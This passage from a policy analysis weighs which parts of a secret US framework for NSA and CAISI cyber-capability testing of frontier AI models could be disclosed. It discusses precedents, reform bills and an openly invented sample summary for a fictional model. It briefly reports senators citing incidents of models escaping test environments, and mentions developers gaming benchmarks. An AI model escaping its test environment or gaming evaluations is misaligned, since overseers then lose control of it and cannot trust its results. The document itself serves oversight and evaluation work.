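In his letter, Budd also takes the order's ambiguous phrase "such a determination" to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. That would give control over disclosure to the agency with the most to hide. Few readers seem to share this interpretation, but the wording allows it.

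Other critics worry more about competence. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the technology industry, points out that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Outsiders learned from published tests that a configuration mistake had given models extra access on AISI's Zero Energy range, and they could spot the short error bars on CAISI's chart of cyber scores for GLM-5.2. If the NSA made a similar mistake in the classified benchmark, only people with clearances could catch it. Treasury and CISA could check the NSA's work, but Treasury is new to the subject and CISA is short of staff.

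Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. If a bank gets a powerful model a month before its competitors, it can repair its systems first, and outsiders can't tell whether the government chose it for a good reason. Protect Democracy argues that the administration doesn't deserve the benefit of the doubt, because it has used regulation to play companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI developers. The supply-chain designation of Anthropic partly supports this argument, but there is no public evidence that officials have chosen trusted partners unfairly.

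Smaller developers have a related complaint, as the administration has generally left them out of its discussions, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Nolan reports that companies working with open-weight models don't know whether they could submit one, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Developers can't plan for rules they haven't seen, even if they are willing to follow them.

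On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signers included Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also wanted Congress to see how the existing system works before writing a law to improve or replace it.

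Defenders such as water utilities also have an interest in disclosure, because they have no reason to bring forward repairs if they don't know that a much better hacking model is about to appear. However, publishing the model's test score wouldn't tell their engineers what to patch, and CISA could give them that advice without releasing any result. Managers can easily put off expensive work, though, if the warning comes without evidence. In June, the Five Eyes agencies asked organisations to make sweeping changes but named no model or test.

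### Whether there is much to hide

Semafor offers a different explanation for the secrecy, that "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and scientific progress to make safe. In its view, nobody really expects the government to certify a model as safe, and the framework is useful because it gives officials a head start on what is coming, including offensive and defensive cyber capabilities they would want to keep private anyway.

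The known details of the framework fit this view. In seven pages, it must explain how a developer asks whether its model is covered, how the government will protect the model, and how the developer and the government will choose trusted partners. According to leaks, it does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The agencies also had only 60 days to build a benchmark in a field with no widely accepted method.

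But the benchmark is separate from the framework. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, and analysts had used Mythos to look for flaws in classified systems. The agencies could have built a serious benchmark from this experience, although they haven't confirmed that they finished one.

If Semafor is right, officials have less reason to worry that developers will train models to pass the test, because little of the test exists yet. They would also have a less respectable motive for secrecy, since publication would show how much they had left undecided. Outside experts could help most at this stage, before the agencies settle on a method and have a stake in defending it.

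### Which secrets are worth keeping

The arguments for secrecy are strong for some items and weak for others. The table gives a judgement on each item, assuming the government published only that item.

| Item | Helps attackers | Lets developers cheat | Exposes the NSA or weak systems | Breaks a company's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and exploits | Yes | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Test conditions, such as the number of attempts | Hardly | Hardly | No | No |
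| Threshold | Hardly | Only if they also know the tasks | Possibly | No |
| Scores before release | Hardly | No | Only for tests on government systems | Yes |
| Scores after release | Somewhat | No | Only for tests on government systems | Hardly |
| Framework text | Only its security details | Hardly | Only its security details | Hardly |
| Names of trusted partners | Somewhat | No | No | Yes |

In deciding what to disclose about the method, the main distinction is between a test's tasks and its conditions. CAISI has already published the conditions while keeping some of the tests private. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, it described how many puzzles it used, how many tokens each model was allowed and how it calculated the ratings. Attackers gain almost nothing from knowing that testers made ten attempts at each task with the safeguards off, but an outside statistician could use those facts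 to estimate how often the benchmark misses a dangerous model. The agencies have good reason, however, to withhold the specific tools and hints that bring out a model's best performance.

Withholding the threshold from the public gives less protection than it seems to. Knowing that a model needs 25 passes out of 50 doesn't help criminals break into anything. Developers might use the number to cheat, but the order lets the agencies share assessments with them, which Axios understands to include the threshold. If so, secrecy keeps the number from researchers and Congress, while the companies with a motive to exploit it can learn it. The strongest remaining argument for secrecy is that if the NSA based the threshold on what foreign services can do, the number might reveal something about those services. The agencies could still describe in general terms what a covered model can do.

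A developer can reasonably object that a score published before release reveals an unfinished product. That objection is weaker after release, when customers and rivals can run their own tests and developers publish many of their own cyber results. Britain's AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and has published the results, which is evidence against the claim that companies share models only if testers keep the results secret. It is weaker evidence about the NSA, whose targets and tools are more sensitive than AISI's simulated networks.

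A published score tells attackers which model to try, but they can find much of that information in a developer's launch announcement. Officials do have a strong case for withholding details of flaws found in tests on government systems until someone has repaired them. Even the number of flaws could help an adversary if it were published with the system's name.

The administration's case for secrecy is weakest on the process. Parts of the framework may deserve protection, such as details of how the government stores submitted models, which could help someone steal their weights. But Axios reports that the framework also includes a provision that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. It is hard to see how publishing that provision could cause grave damage to national security, yet ONCD maintains that it can't reasonably separate any part of the document for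 release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the framework with banking rules, which outside auditors have to understand to recognise a violation. The comparison also supports some secrecy, because US bank regulators publish their rules but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. The equivalent for AI would be a public framework with confidential findings about particular models. The administration has done the opposite in one respect, since CAISI published its findings on Kimi K3 while the framework stayed secret.

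Whether to publish the names of trusted partners is harder to decide. A public list would show criminals which organisations hold a powerful hacking tool, and it would reveal some of a developer's customers to its rivals. Anthropic named only some of the organisations in Project Glasswing. These concerns don't apply to the criteria for choosing partners, which a company that the government turned down could use to judge whether it was treated fairly.

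## What transparency about the assessments would require

Designing a disclosure means choosing what to share, with whom and when. For example, an agency that won't publish a test result can still give the developer the full score on the day of the test, brief a congressional committee in a closed session a week later, and publish a short summary once customers can use the model.

The timing of disclosure gets the least attention, although most reasons for secrecy are temporary. A score reveals little about a company's plans once the model is on sale. An exploit does much less harm after most owners have patched the flaw, and nobody needs to protect test tasks that the agencies have replaced. An agency could set an end date for withholding each piece of information.

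The five Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August asked for "an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). This format is sensible because officials who follow it have to write a public answer and then justify each item they move to the annex. If they start with a classified document, someone has to find time to declassify it later, which often doesn't happen.

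### What to disclose, to whom and when

The table runs from the least to the most sensitive item.

| Item | What the public could get | Who needs more | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Agencies and senior posts, before any test | Committees: who took part in each decision | Lobbyists learn whom to approach |
| Procedure | Everything except details of storage and security, before any test | Developers: the security details | Officials have less room to improvise |
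| Yearly counts | Models submitted, tested, designated and restricted | Committees: the list of models | A small count can identify a model |
| Score ranges | A broad band, after release | Developer and close allies: exact scores | Each band narrows down the threshold |
| Reasons for a decision | Half a page, after release or on the day of a restriction | Developer: the evidence, before the decision if possible; committees: everything | Staff time, and material for a lawsuit |
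| Disagreement between agencies | Its subject, with the other reasons | Committees: the full dissent | Officials may stop writing dissents down |
| Test content | Old tasks, once owners have patched the flaws | Cleared auditors and close allies: current tasks | Leaks, and the work of replacing leaked tasks |

Naming the responsible agency can be hard because the testers and the people who decide may have little to do with each other. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on what Anthropic's suspended models could do. His office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision. If so, a statement that "CAISI evaluated the model" would have been true but would still have misled readers about why Commerce acted. A useful disclosure names the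 post of the official who decided and lists the evidence that official had, but it doesn't need to name individual analysts.

The administration and AI companies have already published one voluntary agreement, the accord from the September meeting at the White House, which Londono (2026) describes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Officials evidently don't think such agreements have to be secret.

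A published procedure should also cover informal requests. The five senators asked how the administration records the model changes it requests "formally or informally", including when it hints at export controls. If an official makes such a request by telephone and nobody writes it down, even a committee with a subpoena will find no record of it. The drawback is that officials must follow the procedure even when they want to act within hours. An emergency clause could let them act that quickly if it required written reasons soon afterwards.

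Scores on the classified benchmark are harder to publish, because exact scores can reveal the threshold. An agency could publish bands instead. If a covered model and an uncovered one both score between 25% and 50%, readers learn only that the threshold is somewhere in that band. They lose less precision than it seems, because even an exact score on a 50-task test is uncertain by about 13 points either way. The developer still needs the exact score to tell whether a repair worked. CAISI's unclassified scores don't need bands once a model is on sale.

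The developer should also get the reasons for a decision before anyone else, so that it can fix a problem or show that the testers made a mistake. The public can usually wait until the model's release, but not when a model is restricted, because customers lose the tool at once and need to know roughly how long it will be unavailable.

Disagreement between agencies is worth disclosing because readers can't tell from a single agreed judgement how divided the agencies were. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons included a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which didn't find a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version released that month omitted this dissent, which the government declassified only after the invasion. Analysts who expect their dissents to be published, however, may prefer to raise them informally.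 A public summary could describe the subject of the disagreement without quoting anyone, and only the committees would receive the full text.

Current test tasks should go only to people who can check them, such as cleared auditors. Allies with their own testing institutes could repeat some of the tests, but they would need the model as well as the tasks. Conner notes that it is still unclear whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

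### Precedents for openness about secret work

The US government already publishes some figures about secret hacking. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), several agencies decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for their own use. The law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to report on this process every year. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years that the agencies had reconsidered. ODNI lists the number known to have been patched as "unknown".

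It is hard to tell whether 39 disclosures is a lot without knowing how many flaws the agencies considered. The share disclosed would be almost nine in ten if they considered 45, but less than one in ten if they considered 400. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains that the House and Senate intelligence committees receive a classified report with the number of flaws submitted for review and the number that agencies excluded. The public learned the figure of 39 only because Senator Ron Wyden posted the appendix, more than a year after the period it covers. Later editions don't appear to be public.

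A similar rule for AI assessments should require the agency itself to publish by a fixed date, and should also make the total number of cases public. The practice of reconsidering old decisions is worth copying too. Officials went back to ten flaws they had decided to keep secret and changed their minds, and they could do the same with withheld test results. In other respects the process is a poor model. Counts can describe most of what happened with flaws, because an agency either discloses a flaw or doesn't, but a count of AI assessments doesn't show whether the tests were good or the judgements sound.

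ODNI has much more experience publishing surveillance statistics. It has released a statistical report every year since 2014, and the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) covers 2025. An early edition, summarised in HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*, reported 1,437 court orders based on probable cause, down from 1,559 in 2016. It also reported an estimated 129,080 targets under Section 702, which allows the government to surveil foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each. Readers can follow such figures from year to year without learning who any target is. The 2025 edition, for example, reported another increase in Section 702 targets.

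This works because the numbers are large. No one can identify a person from a total of 129,080, but only a handful of companies make frontier models, so if the NSA reported one designation in a quarter, most people in the industry could guess the model. Annual totals would hide more but arrive late. ODNI released its figures for 2025 in April 2026, so on that schedule an AI assessment from January 2025 would have been included in public figures 15 months later. At the pace Britain's AISI estimated in February, cyber capabilities double about three times in that period.

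The government could publish a named summary for each model after its release and report only annual counts for the rest, such as models that a developer withdrew or never submitted. Developers would then have less reason to fear that testing an early version would expose a product they later abandoned.

UK AISI's reports are the best precedent for publishing results. They give the test conditions along with the score, so readers can judge how much the result means. The report on Mythos Preview did this, as did the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI.

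The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat (Khanna (2026)). This instruction may be why the Kimi K3 assessment came out during the pause on CAISI's reports. The administration would not need a new law to give CAISI an equally explicit instruction for American models.

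AISI is a weaker precedent for disclosing a decision. It doesn't designate models or restrict their release, so its reports don't give official reasons for such decisions. It mostly tests models on simulated networks, whereas the NSA may use real military systems. It also relies on developers for early access, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Readers can't tell from the published reports whether there are others it didn't publish.

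### Current proposals

Some of the reform proposals would mainly inform other agencies or outside experts, and few would give the public any test results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests two changes to how the government carries out Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It therefore proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluation standards. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud services. The second change is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA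 and CISA.

The second change would do more for the public. A bank that didn't get early access could compare itself with the criteria and ask why it was left out. The research centers would give outsiders some assurance about the benchmark while revealing little of its contents. These centers take no money from AI developers, because their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. They would be well placed to find technical errors, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for them, so they would be in a weaker position to complain publicly if the NSA ignored their findings. Using a center sponsored by another department, or requiring the center to send its findings to Congress, would help.

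*After Mythos*, an IAPS memo by Rosen and Covino, focuses more on what agencies tell each other. It proposes that ODNI become the federal hub for information about AI risk, working with CAISI. ODNI would contribute secret intelligence, and CAISI what it learns from companies and outside evaluators. The hub would send warnings to federal agencies' chief AI officers and to industry, using separate channels for each level of classification.

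The hub that Rosen and Covino propose could have told CISA what the NSA was finding in April, when CISA had a briefing on Mythos Preview but no access to it. Someone would also have to write a version of the findings for people without clearances, which would help a water company but wouldn't necessarily become public. Rosen and Covino wrote before the executive order, and the president has since put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of a task force on AI, so their idea now fits the government's structure better. They also want $84 million a year for CAISI, accreditation for outside evaluators, and tests of models that companies use only internally, including models they haven't announced.

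Of the legislative proposals, Senator Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, goes furthest. A developer would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would have a week to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. NIST would keep a registry of publicly available frontier models, in which developers could attest that they had submitted a model for testing. If NIST made the registry public, outsiders could at least check whether a model had gone through the process.

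The bill would also create an AI Risk Board inside NIST, with members chosen by NIST, Commerce, CISA, the NSA and Treasury, as well as outside experts. The board would develop evaluations and a standard format for model cards, in which developers describe their models. It would have to announce its meetings and keep minutes, but it could close a session to discuss classified material, software flaws, threats or business secrets. Most discussions of a particular model would probably involve one of these. The bill's testing section doesn't require the NSA to publish its results, so the public could learn that the agency had a model for three weeks without learning what it found.

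Two less prominent provisions may matter more for disclosure. One would let researchers who use the NSA's test environment publish their work, restricted only as needed to protect classified or proprietary information. The other would require ODNI to tell the intelligence committees how many flaws AI systems are finding, how that volume affects the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and whether faster discovery by attackers changes the case for telling vendors. If an attacker's model is likely to find the same flaw next month, the government gains little by keeping it secret. A public database of AI incidents would also add some information, although companies' reports to it would be exempt from FOIA.

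Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want many more organisations to test AI models. Their letter of 13 October asked that CAISI, the Energy Department and its laboratories be able to test models independently, alongside qualified third parties, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models had escaped test environments or taken other unexpected actions. Cantwell's own plan from the week before is stricter and includes mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing, according to Stiffler (2026), *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*.

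More testers won't produce more disclosure unless their contracts let them publish what they find. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the terms on which METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI invited the group and controls who sees its unreleased models. METR can publish some findings, such as those about potentially catastrophic risks, but nondisclosure agreements restrict what it can say about the rest. The publication rule in Warner's bill would be a useful addition to the senators' plan.

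The two senators wrote again on 17 November, this time mainly about defence. They asked for standards that make the behaviour of AI agents verifiable through testing and open to audits (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They also want the task force under Jay Clayton, which they call the Super Intelligence Task Force, to write a plan that assigns responsibilities to agencies and sets measurable milestones. Making that plan public would settle who is responsible, which is the least demanding item in the table above.

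In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed in its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) that CAISI develop standard disclosure formats as well as tests. Standard formats would be valuable because readers can't compare two models if one summary gives the best of five attempts and the other gives the average. ARI would also make federal contracts depend on a completed evaluation. Representative Obernolte drafted the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on federal oversight whose full title includes transparency, independent evaluation and reporting.

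These bills will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass them, but a committee investigation could make assessments public sooner than a new law would. On 2 December, House Democrats signalled that they plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

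### Cost, delay, leaks and lost cooperation

A short public summary would cost little. If a CAISI specialist needed five working days to write one, it would cost about $6,600, based on 260 working days a year and the $342,000 annual cost per employee that Egan and her co-authors estimated. Twenty summaries would cost about $132,000, or 1.3% of CAISI's budget. Review by the NSA and the developer would probably take more staff time than the writing. Outside auditors would cost even more. The Federation of American Scientists says the research centers already have contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. That removes the setup cost, but those specialists have other work, and someone would have to pay for their time.

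Delay is a serious objection to any check required before release. The executive order gives the government at most 30 days with a model, and Warner's bill would guarantee only 21. An auditor who needed two weeks would take up much of the testing time. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor adds time. The agencies could avoid much of the delay by having the auditor examine the benchmark between releases and then check a sample of finished assessments. Publishing a summary after release wouldn't add any delay.

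The risk of leaks depends on what an agency shares and with how many people. A summary without tasks or exploits contains little sensitive information, but the full record includes both, and Warner's board could give more people access to it. Members would need Top Secret clearances, but some could work for AI developers. The bill bars these members from votes and deliberations that would directly benefit their employers, but not from learning general information about a test that would help their employers prepare for it. The Commerce Secretary could restrict their access to classified information, and should probably keep them away from current tasks altogether.

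Secrecy hasn't prevented leaks. Parts of the voluntary framework reached the press within days, and a second-hand remark about Mythos became a story about a breach at the NSA. Reporters could have checked the remark against a dated official summary if there had been one.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers might stop cooperating. They can refuse to submit a model, and a public record of bad results could make refusal more attractive. AISI's publications suggest that an assessor can be open and still get early access to models, but they may not show what would happen after a very damaging result. Warner's bill would remove the option of refusing, but it couldn't make a company's engineers cooperate willingly.

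If a developer can veto publication after seeing the result, the public record will be misleading. If ten models were tested and the developers of the three that did badly blocked the summaries, the public would see only seven reassuring reports. Developers and the government should therefore agree before the first test on what will be published. The developer could then have a few days to point out factual errors and confidential details, but could not change the judgement. Some developers might still refuse to submit their models, but the annual count of models never submitted would at least show how often this happened.

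### A specimen public summary

Everything in this example is invented, including the developer, Larkfield, and its model, Tern 4. In it, the agencies publish the summary a week after the model's public release.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Tern 4, build of 1 March 2027. Larkfield released a later build on 19 April. CAISI repeated 30 tasks on that build and found no clear change |
| Dates | Government access: 2–31 March. Determination: 26 March. Summary: 26 April |
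| Testers | CAISI ran the unclassified tests and the NSA ran the classified benchmark. Larkfield supplied computing power but did not see the tasks |
| Safeguards | Off for all capability tests. On for a separate five-day search for jailbreaks |
| Tests | 120 exploit-writing tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Ten runs on a simulated hospital network with automatic defences but no security staff. The model started with an ordinary employee's account and had no human help |
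| Results | First attempt: 54 of 120 tasks (45%; 95% interval 36–54%). At least one success in five attempts: 71 tasks (59%; 50–68%). Network: 4 of 10 runs (40%; 17–69%). Classified benchmark: 50–75% band |
| Comparison | The best model already on sale solved 41 tasks on the first attempt and completed the network once in ten runs |
| Judgement | Tern 4 adds a moderate risk for organisations that take more than two weeks to install patches. Confidence: medium, because five days is a short time to look for jailbreaks |
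| Dissent | CISA considers the added risk to water utilities high, because many need months to install patches. The NSA and CAISI think the evidence is too weak, because no test included water-control equipment |
| Action | The NSA's director designated Tern 4 a covered frontier model. Larkfield repaired one jailbreak, which then failed in 196 of 200 attempts. CISA told hospitals and water utilities which repairs to do first. The government did not restrict the release |
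| Withheld | Current tasks, exploits, the exact benchmark score and the threshold: classified. Design of the safeguards: Larkfield's confidential information. Details of three unpatched flaws: classified until the vendors publish patches. Officials will review all of this on 1 October 2027 |

Disclosing this seems to do little harm. An attacker would learn that Tern 4 is better at hacking than its rivals, but Larkfield would probably have advertised that anyway. Readers would also learn that the threshold is no higher than 75%, because the model is covered and scored no more than that.

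Defenders and critics could both use the same page. A water company could see that CISA was worried and start its repairs early, even though the other agencies disagreed. A statistician would notice the wide interval for the network result and might ask for more runs next time. A reporter could ask why nobody tested water-control equipment. If criminals later jailbroke Tern 4 within a week, Congress would know that the testers had spent only five days looking for jailbreaks and had admitted that this was too short for a confident judgement.

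Filling the summary with standard phrases would make it less useful. "Moderate risk" means little by itself, so the agencies should state which organisations would be at risk and how slow their patching would have to be. Officials should also define their confidence levels once and use them consistently, or they will end up using "medium" for whatever they can most easily agree on.

### A checklist for a real disclosure

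Few real disclosures will include everything in the specimen. These questions help distinguish an informative disclosure from a press release, and the first three matter most for claims based on tests.

1. Which version did the testers have, and is it the one people can use?
2. Were the safeguards on or off for each result?
3. How many tasks and attempts were there, and is the score an average or the best of several tries?
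4. What access did the model start with, and how much did people help it?
5. How did a model that was already available do on the same tests?
6. Who made the decision, what evidence did they have, and do the dates show that the evaluation came first?
7. Did any agency disagree, and about what?
8. Did the agency commit to publishing before it knew the result?
9. What is missing, on what legal ground, and when will officials look at it again?
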